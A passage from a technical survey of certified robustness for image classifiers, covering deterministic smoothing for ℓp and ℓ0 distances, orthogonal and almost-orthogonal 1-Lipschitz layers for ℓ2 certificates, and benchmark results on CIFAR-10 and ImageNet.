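They instead built a list of B equally likely outcomes, each a width and a cut position, and repeated some outcomes to give them more weight. Each pixel goes through the whole list once, starting from its own fixed offset, so B evaluations give the exact average. The list only approximates g, which is enough because the theorem only requires the separation probability not to exceed g. For each value of p, an integer program took about ten minutes or less to find a list of 1,000 outcomes whose separation probability stays below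 g and within 0.02 of it. Higher noise levels only need more blank outcomes on the list. At λ = 9 this takes 18,000 evaluations, about four times as many as DSSN needs at that λ, but far fewer than the 100,000 of ordinary randomized smoothing.

### Results for fractional distances

DSSN provides a baseline because its ℓ1 certificates also imply ℓp certificates. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so |δᵢ|^p is never smaller than |δᵢ|, and an ℓ1 radius R above 1 implies an ℓp radius of R^(1/p). The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 across seven noise levels, with or without stability training.

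| Distance | Radius | Complete changes covered | DSSN, converted | Random widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1/2 | 10 | 3 | 42.69% | 56.74% |
| ℓ1/2 | 30 | 5 | 32.07% | 45.05% |
| ℓ1/2 | 80 | 8 | 6.98% | 16.28% |
| ℓ1/3 | 90 | 4 | 35.54% | 55.66% |
| ℓ1/3 | 270 | 6 | 28.06% | 46.92% |
| ℓ1/3 | 720 | 8 | 6.07% | 20.84% |

At the ℓ1/3 radius of 720, the better classifier also has higher clean accuracy, 64.30% compared with 50.11%. At high noise the two methods use essentially the same radius formula, so Levine and Feizi attribute the whole improvement to a more accurate base classifier. At λ = 9, without stability training, the base classifier correctly classifies 49.54% of noisy images under DSSN, 60.75% with p = 1/2 and 65.39% with p = 1/3.

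Part of that accuracy comes from giving the network both ends of each interval, since the midpoint no longer determines them when widths vary. With midpoints alone, certified accuracy at the ℓ1/2 radius of 10 is 49.83%, roughly halfway between DSSN and the full method. Feeding in the midpoints twice gives 49.78%, so the larger input layer does not explain the gain.

The method also works on ImageNet. With p = 1/2, one model certified many of the 500 images tested to a radius close to 80 and kept a clean accuracy above 50%.

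### Counting changed pixels

As p approaches 0, the ℓp distance becomes the ℓ0 distance, which counts the changed coordinates regardless of how much each one changes. Splitting noise then leaves each pixel either fully visible or blank in any given evaluation, and visible in exactly one of the n evaluations.

The certificate follows from a simple vote count. Changing one pixel can alter only one vote, so a class that leads by m votes still wins after any change to fewer than m/2 pixels. If the top class has 70 of 100 votes and the runner-up has 10, an attacker can change any 29 pixels without altering the prediction.

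This is close to randomized ablation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which classifies random subsets of an image's pixels. The exact version certifies somewhat less, particularly on ImageNet. Two altered pixels sometimes fall in the same random subset and affect only one vote, whereas an attacker facing a fixed division can choose pixels that all affect different votes. But the exact version needs much less computation. On ImageNet it took at most 100 evaluations per image and averaged 0.13 seconds on one graphics card, while randomized ablation took 11,000 evaluations and 16 seconds on four cards, for certificates with 95% confidence.

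Bound propagation can certify ordinary networks against the same attacks, but it works with convex sets, and the ℓ0 ball is not convex. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, showed that the smallest convex set containing the ℓ0 ball is the intersection of a box and a stretched ℓ1 ball. They derived linear bounds that are exact over that set.

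### Exponents above 1

The same construction does not give a distribution for p = 2, because with g(z) = z²/(2λ) the density −w · g″(w) is negative.

No other distribution of cuts would work either. If a pixel value moves from 0 to 1 in 100 steps of 0.01, any cut that separates 0 from 1 must separate the two ends of at least one step. The probability of separating 0 from 1 is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities for the steps. If each of those were at most the squared step length divided by 2λ, the sum would be at most 0.01/(2λ). With a million steps it would be at most 0.000001/(2λ), and this bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The probability of separating 0 from 1 must then be zero, which leaves every pixel blank.

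The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms do not fit the theorem's form, since one is the square root of a sum and the other is a maximum. Converting an ℓ1 certificate to either norm is valid but gives only small radii. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ1 radius of 4 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of about 0.07 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, a third of one brightness level. In 2022, Levine and Feizi left deterministic ℓp certification on ImageNet for p above 1, particularly ℓ2, as an open problem.

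### Using the limits of the pixel range

Voracek and Hein's formulae significantly increase certified ℓ1 robustness using the same classifier, noise distribution and votes. The ordinary ℓ1 certificate covers every point within the radius, including points with pixel values below 0 or above 1. They observe that a defender can trivially detect such inputs, so a certificate need only cover valid images.

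Uniform noise illustrates where extra radius can come from. Its standard certificate replaces the non-overlapping fraction of the two cubes, 1 − ∏(1 − |δᵢ|/2λ), with the sum ∑|δᵢ|/2λ, which is exact only if the whole change falls on one pixel value. But one value cannot change by more than 1, so a valid change of ℓ1 size 4 must involve at least four values. The worst case is four complete changes, and for whole-number radii r in general the fraction is at most

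1 − (1 − 1/(2λ))^r.

At λ = 6.06 and r = 4, this is 29.1%, compared with 33.0% from the sum. A margin of 0.66 would then certify a radius of about 4.66 instead of 4, and the radius for a unanimous vote would rise from 6.06 to 8.05.

This calculation relies on independent noise in each pixel, so it does not apply to DSSN. In the example with two pixels and five cuts, the two inputs look different in 40% of the evaluations. Independent cuts would separate them only 36% of the time, so a certificate based on that figure would be wrong for linked cuts. At λ = 6.06, a complete change to one pixel value affects 255 of DSSN's 3,091 evaluations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who can change four of them completely can probably find four that affect separate sets of evaluations, which would make the full loss of 33% possible.

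*Certified Adversarial Robustness With Domain Constraints*, a thesis from the University of Tübingen, shows that floating-point errors invalidate the guarantee in standard implementations of sampled smoothing, and offers a fix.

### Exact averages for decision stumps

Independent noise allows an exact average if the base classifier is simple enough. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* computes this average for stumps, which are classifiers that threshold a single feature.

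For example, three stumps on three different features might vote for class A under noise with probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. These probabilities come directly from the noise distribution. With uniform noise between −1 and 1, a feature with value 0.3 exceeds a threshold of 0.5 with probability exactly 0.4. Because the noise is independent across features, the probability of a majority for A is also exact. Adding the probabilities of the four winning combinations gives 0.6.

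With hundreds of stumps, there would be too many combinations to list. Dynamic programming avoids this by adding one feature at a time and storing only the probability of each possible running total. Stumps that share a feature are handled in the same step, since the same noise affects them all. The resulting certificate is deterministic, and the method can cover numerical and categorical features jointly.

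One such ensemble, trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, certified 82.7% of test images at an ℓ1 radius of 5. With λ = 2, every learned threshold was below −1 or above 1.9, outside the range of pixel values. A threshold of −1 can still help distinguish black pixels from white ones, because the noisy value of a black pixel falls below −1 a quarter of the time and that of a white pixel never does. However, the task is much easier than CIFAR-10, and a sum of single-feature comparisons cannot represent the interactions between pixels that a deep network uses.

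### The 2026 figures from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

The sampled ℓ1 baselines have changed little since 2020. In an ℓ1 comparison published in April 2026, Lin and colleagues compared their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), with Laplace and uniform noise methods from 2019 and 2020, but not with DSSN. LBS reached much higher figures than those baselines on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ℓ1 radius 0.5 | ℓ1 radius 3 |
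|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, sampled | 69.8% | 29.2% |
| DSSN, best training | 72.25% | 42.67% |
| LBS, Laplace noise | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| LBS, uniform noise | 86.1% | 81.0% |

LBS doesn't require training on noisy images or running the network on thousands of noisy copies. It replaces all but the last layer of the network with a linear approximation around x. Under noise, the class scores of this approximation are roughly Gaussian, with a mean and covariance that LBS can calculate. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution over lists of class probabilities. LBS draws 100,000 lists, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, computes a confidence bound from the count and uses it in the usual radius formula.

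The confidence bound accounts for chance in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Laplace bridge when the covariance is small, but the proof starts from Gaussian scores and so omits the error of the linear approximation. They do not reduce the certified radius to allow for either error. They acknowledge that their theory covers only Gaussian noise and ℓ2, and leave other noise to future work.

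A linear approximation is reliable only for small noise. Certifying an ℓ1 radius of 3 with uniform noise requires a λ of at least 3. On CIFAR-10, the noise then has a typical ℓ2 length of at least 96, which is larger than the ℓ2 distance of 55 between an all-black image and an all-white one.

Lin and colleagues' ℓ2 results indicate how large the error can be. For networks trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, while LBS certified 85.4%. An image counts at radius 0 if the correct class has a proven majority of the vote. Sampling measures that vote directly and with little error, yet it could not confirm the majority LBS reported for roughly three-quarters of the images.

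The smoothing theorem also does not apply to the approximation itself, because it compares averages of one fixed base classifier at two inputs, whereas LBS builds a new linear approximation at every input. LBS therefore gives neither an exact nor a high-probability guarantee for the smoothed network, and its 84.3% and 76.1% are not comparable with the certified accuracies of DSSN or of sampled uniform noise.

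## Orthogonal convolutions for ℓ2 certificates

Splitting noise cannot certify robustness in the ℓ2 norm, and Gaussian smoothing certifies it only with high probability. A network can provide a deterministic ℓ2 certificate if its layers keep its Lipschitz constant at 1. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, which can be computed from a single forward pass. The difficulty is keeping the constant at 1 without making the network's outputs vary so little with the input that the margins shrink to almost nothing.

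### Why a cap on each layer is not enough

A linear layer's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value. Its smaller singular values are the factors by which it scales inputs in other directions. Spectral normalization brings the constant down to 1 by dividing all the weights by the largest singular value.

This division shrinks the other singular values too. If a layer scales three perpendicular directions by factors of 2, 1 and 0.5, the normalized layer scales them by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. After ten such layers with the same directions, a signal in the second direction shrinks to about a thousandth of its original length.

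Gradients shrink in the same way. Training passes the gradient of the loss backwards through the network, and each linear layer multiplies it by the transpose of its weight matrix, which has the same singular values as the matrix itself. A layer with Lipschitz constant 1 therefore never lengthens the gradient and usually shortens it. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, call this gradient norm attenuation. The early layers learn slowly, and the finished network is much flatter than a constant of 1 allows. If its steepest slope is 0.1, the certificate still divides by 1, but the network can separate the scores of two images only a tenth as far as a network with slope 1 can, so its margins and certified radii are smaller.

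An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so all its singular values equal 1 and it preserves the length of signals and gradients. If every layer preserves gradient length, the difference between two class scores has a gradient of length exactly √2 at almost every input, which is the worst case used in the formula M/√2. The radius is still a lower bound, because the direction of steepest descent can change from one input to another.

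A layer with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs can preserve the ℓ2 norm of either the signal or the gradient, but not both. It can preserve the signal's norm if it has more outputs than inputs, and the gradient's norm if it has fewer. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases.

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, compared spectral normalization with their orthogonal layer in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Spectral normalization gave a clean accuracy of 71.69% and a certified accuracy of 55.71% at radius 36/255. The orthogonal layer gave 75.33% and 59.16%.

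### Why an orthogonal kernel does not give an orthogonal convolution

A convolutional layer computes each output pixel from a small patch of the input, often 3 by 3 pixels, using the same weights, called the kernel, at every position. Each pixel holds several numbers, called channels. For a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels, the layer amounts to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, and this matrix has to be orthogonal.

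Orthogonalizing the kernel alone does not achieve this. For example, the single-channel 2 by 2 kernel with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is an orthogonal matrix. On a uniform image, every output pixel is the input value times the sum of the weights, so the layer stretches the image by a factor of 1.2. On vertical stripes that alternate between 1 and −1, the factor is 1.6. The patches overlap, so each input pixel contributes to four output pixels, and the kernel's orthogonality does not control how those contributions combine.

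Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, flip its sign. Orthogonal convolutions become useful only with several channels, because different combinations of channels can then shift in different directions.

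### BCOP: composing small kernels

Li and colleagues used this freedom in Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP). Its building block splits the channel vector at each pixel into two perpendicular parts, leaves one part in place and moves the other to the neighbouring pixel. The split uses a projector P, a symmetric matrix with P² = P, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest. Written as a kernel two pixels wide, the block is

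[P, I − P].

Each block uses a projector to split the channel vector at every pixel into two perpendicular parts, then moves one part to the next pixel. This preserves length because every part ends up in exactly one place and the two parts that arrive at a pixel are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. A K by K kernel combines K − 1 vertical and K − 1 horizontal blocks with an orthogonal matrix H that mixes the channels within each pixel. A 3 by 3 kernel therefore needs four projectors, one per block.

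BCOP builds a projector P from an unconstrained matrix by orthogonalizing the matrix's columns to get R, then setting P = RRᵀ. The orthogonalization repeats the update A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)), which pushes every singular value towards 1. Composing the blocks introduces no error, but the update stops after a finite number of steps, and Singla and Feizi point out in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) that BCOP has no bound on the resulting error.

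BCOP produces an ordinary K by K kernel that can be stored after training, so inference takes no more computation than with a standard convolution. During training, the computation needed to construct the kernel does not depend on the size of the image.

BCOP's weakness is in optimization. The rank of a projector (the dimension of the subspace it projects onto) is a whole number, so the small steps of gradient descent cannot change it. Li and colleagues proved that even one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with n channels and kernel size K form 2(K − 1)n + 2 disconnected pieces, or 258 for 64 channels and kernel size 3. Training cannot leave the piece it starts in. BCOP fixes every rank at half the number of channels. Doubling the channels then makes every combination of ranks reachable, but requires four times as many parameters. Even so, in two dimensions BCOP covers only some of the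 orthogonal convolutions.

### Cayley: one inverse per frequency

Trockman and Kolter avoid the huge matrix with a Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel of an image as a sum of wave patterns. A convolution with wrap-around edges acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the vector of channel values by a small complex matrix. An s by s image with c channels gives s² such matrices, each c by c. The Fourier transform preserves length, so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when every small matrix is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal.

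The Cayley transform makes them so. It starts from any square matrix B, forms the skew-symmetric matrix A = B − Bᵀ, for which Aᵀ = −A, and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For complex matrices, the conjugate transpose replaces the ordinary transpose. The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary, so adding 1 to them cannot give 0.

A 2 by 2 example shows the steps. Let A have rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).

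- I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
- I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its determinant is 1.25, so its inverse has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
- The product Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

Each row of Q has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the two rows are perpendicular. Q rotates the plane by about 53° and leaves every length unchanged.

In general, an entry a gives a rotation by 2 arctan(a), which approaches 180° as a grows but never reaches it. A rotation by 180° has the eigenvalue −1, and the Cayley transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with that eigenvalue. Multiplying by fixed, random sign changes can make these matrices reachable, but Trockman and Kolter found no improvement.

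The formula has no truncation. In 32-bit arithmetic, the ratio of output length to input length stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001 for layers that did not reduce the number of channels. The s² matrix inversions take the most computation in training, and a Cayley layer took between half and four times as long as BCOP, depending on the architecture. After training, one can store the matrices for all frequencies. Converting them back into a kernel would make the kernel as large as the image, so, as Brau and colleagues explain, the layer stays in the frequency domain and needs a Fourier transform and its inverse for every image.

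### SOC: a truncated exponential

Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC), by Singla and Feizi, also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix but takes its exponential:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

If A is a skew-symmetric matrix, exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. To make a convolution skew-symmetric, Skew Orthogonal Convolutions (SOC) takes any kernel, flips it horizontally and vertically, swaps its input and output channels, and subtracts the result from the original. SOC doesn't need to write out the large matrix A, because applying A to an image means convolving the image with the skew kernel, and applying A² means convolving it twice. The layer therefore sums repeated convolutions, weighted as in the exponential series.

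Only finitely many terms of the series can be computed. For the 2 by 2 matrix above, the full exponential is a rotation with entries of about 0.878 and 0.479. Three terms give 0.875 and 0.5, which stretches every vector by 0.8%. After k terms, the error is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. Singla and Feizi found values below 1.8 in trained networks, so the error is at most 0.05 with the six terms they use in training and 0.0000024 with the twelve they use at evaluation.

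Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, cite a warning that this truncation can push a layer's constant above 1. It can, but with twelve terms the excess adds up to only about 0.01% over 40 layers. A certificate could account for it by reducing each radius by that proportion.

SOC trained faster than BCOP and lost much less certified accuracy in deep networks. With 20 layers, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 77 seconds with SOC and 170 with BCOP. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 59.16% for SOC and 58.01% for BCOP with five layers, but 54.36% and 38.87% with 40 layers. SOC reached its highest certified accuracy, 61.92%, with 20 layers, so accuracy did not keep rising with depth even though SOC preserves gradients.

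At inference, however, SOC with twelve terms needs eleven convolutions where an ordinary layer needs one. Singla and Feizi made the gradient computation faster in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022), but the repeated convolutions remained. Brau and colleagues say these convolutions make SOC impossible to cache.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) shows how to combine the repeated convolutions into one explicit kernel, which can in principle be cached. For a 3 by 3 kernel and twelve terms, the combined kernel is 23 by 23. *Orthogonium* (2026), which describes a software library of orthogonal layers, reports that caching has limited benefit in practice because convolution software is optimized for small kernels.

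### LOT: an inverse square root

Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, objected that SOC favours layers close to the identity, because it keeps A small so that the series converges quickly. Their Layer-wise Orthogonal Training (LOT) uses

W = (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V,

where V is an unconstrained matrix. The formula keeps V's directions but replaces all its singular values with 1. Multiplying V by a positive number changes nothing, and every orthogonal matrix is reachable, since an orthogonal V gives W = V.

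Like Cayley, LOT works frequency by frequency. It computes the inverse square root of M = VVᵀ by Newton's iteration, which starts from Y = M and Z = I and repeats

Y ← ½Y(3I − ZY), Z ← ½(3I − ZY)Z,

using the old Y and Z in both updates, until Z is close to M^(−1/2). If V has a singular value of 0.5, the corresponding entry of M is 0.25 and Z should reach 2. It takes the values 1, 1.375, 1.738, 1.951 and 1.998, so after four steps the layer's singular value is 0.999. A singular value of 0.01 takes far longer, because Z has to reach 100 and grows by at most half in each step.

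In exact arithmetic, stopping early leaves singular values slightly below 1, never above it, so the layer shrinks gradients somewhat but the certificate stays valid. Rounding errors are a bigger concern. Xu and colleagues sometimes found the iteration unstable in 32-bit precision. Lai and colleagues tried a common random initialization instead of the identity that Xu and colleagues recommend, and the layer was still not orthogonal after 50 iterations.

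Training takes a lot of computation because every update runs the iteration at every frequency and differentiates through it. For inference, Xu and colleagues run the iteration once in 64-bit precision and store the result, so the only overhead is the Fourier transforms. They reported that evaluation took a third as long as with SOC. With 40 layers, LOT reached a certified accuracy of 63.50% at radius 36/255, compared with 59.04% for the best earlier method.

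### BRO: a reflection

The Block Reflector Orthogonal (BRO) layer, which Lai and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, needs no iteration. Its formula is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is a projector onto the subspace that the columns of V span. Subtracting P once would remove that part of a vector, and subtracting it twice reverses the part's sign. W is symmetric, and since P² = P,

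WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Its entries have the same absolute values as those in the Cayley example, but this matrix reflects the plane instead of rotating it.

With n columns, BRO inverts only an n by n matrix at each frequency, and Lai and colleagues set n between an eighth and a half of the number of channels. A single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal transformation, because W always has n eigenvalues equal to −1 and the rest equal to 1. It cannot produce the 53° rotation, for example, although two reflections in succession can. A square V would be useless, because the layer would be −I whatever the values in V.

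LOT and BRO both pad the image with zeros before the Fourier transform so that opposite edges do not affect each other, and usually trim the border afterwards. Trimming slightly reduces the signal's norm, but it cannot increase the distance between two signals, so the certificate remains valid.

| Layer | Method | Exact or truncated | What one can store | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
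| BCOP | Composed projector blocks | Truncated orthogonalization | K by K kernel | One convolution |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Exact | Matrix per frequency | Fourier transforms and products |
| SOC | exp(A) | Truncated series | Only a much larger kernel | Eleven convolutions |
| LOT | (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V | Truncated iteration | Matrix per frequency | Fourier transforms and products |
| BRO | I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ | Exact | Matrix per frequency | Fourier transforms and products |

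Lai and colleagues timed three of these layers in a ten-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. At the largest width, a training epoch took 53 seconds with SOC, 64 with BRO and 302 with LOT. Inference took 12.4 seconds with SOC, 1.6 with BRO and 5.8 with LOT. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, LOT ran out of memory at that width.

### Activations that keep the gradient

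Orthogonal layers preserve the gradient's length, but a network also needs nonlinear activations between them, and these can shrink the gradient. ReLU passes no gradient through negative values. If half of the values are negative and the gradient is spread evenly across all of them, each activation reduces its length to 71% of its previous value, leaving 3% after ten activations. A ReLU network can avoid this only by keeping its values positive, but then ReLU does nothing and the network is linear.

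*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) replaced ReLU with GroupSort, an activation that divides the values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns (3, −1, 2, 5) into (3, −1, 5, 2). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the ℓ2 norm of signals and gradients. It is still nonlinear because the rearrangement depends on the input.

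The absolute value function, |x|, is an example of what a network loses with ReLU. A first layer can turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) without changing its length. After ReLU, the largest multiple of |x| that an output layer with a weight vector of length 1 can produce is |x|/2, using weights of 1/√2 for both values. MaxMin turns the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|.

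Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, generalized sorting to Householder activations. Given a vector v of length 1, the activation is

σ(z) = z if v·z > 0, and z − 2(v·z)v otherwise.

The Householder activation leaves z unchanged on one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to a unit vector v, and reflects z across that plane from the other side. Points on the plane do not move, so the function is continuous, and both cases preserve length. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two values when the first is smaller, which gives MaxMin. A network can also learn v during training. Singla and colleagues proved that if a continuous, piecewise linear activation preserves gradient norms, its linear maps on either side of a boundary between pieces must differ by such a reflection.

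### How much can such a network represent?

Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks with MaxMin activations can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set of inputs, even with limits on their weights. For the ℓ2 norm, each row of the first weight matrix has an ℓ2 length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) specifies that the error can be small at all inputs at once.

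This is possible because every 1-Lipschitz function f is a minimum of maxima of linear functions with slope 1. The value f(x) is the minimum of f(y) + ‖x − y‖₂ over all points y, because choosing y = x gives f(x) and no other choice gives less. The distance ‖x − y‖₂ is in turn the maximum of u·(x − y) over all vectors u of length 1. A fine grid of points y and directions u approximates f. The network's first layer can compute the linear functions, and MaxMin can compute the maxima and minima.

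ReLU networks have no such guarantee. Anil and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with the same kind of limit on row sums cannot approximate even |x|.

The theorem does not cover the orthogonal networks in this section, whose later layers limit the ℓ2 norm instead of the row sums. Anil and colleagues left that case open, though in experiments they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) later proved universal approximation for a family of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, and *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) studies approximation by MaxMin networks with explicit norm limits on each layer. Even when a theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, training may not find it.

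### Progress on CIFAR-10

Researchers usually report ℓ2 certificates at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. These radii cover only small changes. The smallest allows one pixel value to change by 36 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about two-thirds of a level each. The table uses figures that Lai and colleagues compiled for networks trained without extra data.

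| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, large | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC, 20 layers | 2021 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT, 20 layers | 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| SOC, 20 layers, refined | 2022 | 40 million | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 38.1% |
| BRONet-L | 2025 | 68 million | 81.0% | 70.2% | 57.1% | 43.0% |
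| BRONet-L, new training loss | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |

In four years, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by more than 9 percentage points without a loss of clean accuracy, which rose by 7.

BRONet differs from the Cayley network in more than its orthogonal layer. It has more than three times as many parameters and a different architecture. Its first layer is an ordinary convolution rather than an orthogonal one, with a training penalty that limits its Lipschitz constant.

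Singla and colleagues also changed the last layer, no longer requiring its rows to be perpendicular and only fixing their length at 1. The certificate then divides by a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows for the two classes. This constant is the usual √2 if the rows are perpendicular and smaller if they point in similar directions, as the rows for similar classes can. The change helps most when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, it raised a 15-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 4.71 percentage points and its clean accuracy by 4.80.

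When Lai and colleagues compared different layers in the same architecture, the differences were much smaller than those in the table. With generated images added to the training data, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 78.3% for BRO, 78.2% for SOC, 77.7% for Cayley and 76.4% for LOT. The comparison was not entirely even, because memory limits allowed only six Cayley layers and two LOT layers, compared with twelve for the other methods. Ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their Lipschitz constants reached 78.1%, so exact orthogonality seems to matter less in this architecture than its early advocates suggested.

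BRONet also loses its lead at larger radii. AOL, an approximately orthogonal layer that needs less compute, reaches 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 108/255, although its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack indicates how much robustness the certificates may fail to prove. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on a smaller BRONet. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 69.9% of test images were certified and 76.1% were still classified correctly under attack. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, a gap of 22 points.

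## Cheaper 1-Lipschitz layers and what each costs

An ℓ2 certificate requires only that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. Orthogonal layers fix every singular value at 1, which requires matrix inversions, iterations or repeated convolutions. Several layers that need less computation guarantee only that no singular value exceeds 1, and rely on training to keep the smaller ones from shrinking.

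### AOL: rescaling the columns

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, proposed the AOL layer, which divides each column i of an ordinary weight matrix P by √sᵢ, where sᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP. The entries of PᵀP are the dot products between the columns of P, so columns that are long or overlap with many others are divided by larger numbers.

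The proof that the rescaled matrix W has a constant of at most 1 takes a few lines. Let v be any vector, and let wᵢ = vᵢ/√sᵢ, so that Wv = Pw. Then

‖Wv‖² = ∑ᵢⱼ (PᵀP)ᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ ≤ ∑ᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ · ½(wᵢ² + wⱼ²) = ∑ᵢ sᵢwᵢ² = ∑ᵢ vᵢ² = ‖v‖².

The inequality holds because the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The next step collects the terms in wᵢ², whose coefficients add up to sᵢ because PᵀP is symmetric.

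Take the matrix P with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

- PᵀP has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 3.
- Dividing the columns by √2 and √3 gives W with rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577).
- The singular values of W are 1 and about 0.41.

The original singular values were 1.62 and 0.62. Spectral normalization would have divided both by 1.62, leaving 1 and 0.38, so AOL shrinks the weaker direction slightly less here. AOL can also shrink a matrix more than the 1-Lipschitz bound requires. For three columns of length 1 that point 120° apart in a plane, the largest singular value after rescaling is only 0.87.

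The correct exponent of sᵢ is −1/2. Prach and Lampert multiply column i by sᵢ to this power, as do Brau and colleagues in their table of layers, but Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) print −1 in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. With −1, a layer with the single weight 0.5 would have s = 0.25 and a rescaled weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, which doubles every distance. With −1/2, the rescaled weight is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The mistake would be easy to miss with the example matrix, because −1 gives it a constant of 0.64, but halving all its entries first would raise that constant to 1.27.

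In a convolution, the dot products between columns are overlaps between shifted copies of the kernel. The one-dimensional kernel (1, 1) overlaps with its shifted copies by 1, 2 and 1, so s = 4 and the rescaled kernel is (0.5, 0.5), which averages neighbouring pixels. Each input channel needs only one divisor, and the time to compute it doesn't depend on image size. Building the divisors into the weights after training makes inference as fast as with an ordinary convolution.

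The name stands for "almost-orthogonal Lipschitz". If the columns of P are perpendicular, the rescaling only sets their lengths to 1. If they overlap, the layer shrinks some directions and the network's scores vary less, so training tends to favour perpendicular columns without an explicit penalty. In a trained layer that Prach and Lampert examined, most columns had lengths close to 1 and most overlaps were close to 0.

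### How AOL reaches 49% at the largest radius

On CIFAR-10, the largest AOL network certifies 64.0% of test images at radius 36/255 and 49.0% at 108/255. Most later networks certify fewer images at 108/255, but AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

Much of this trade-off comes from training. Prach and Lampert used a loss function with an adjustable offset, which sets how far the correct class's score should exceed the others. Each offset corresponds to a target radius. They trained their smallest network with five offsets, scaling the loss's temperature in proportion.

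| Target radius | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

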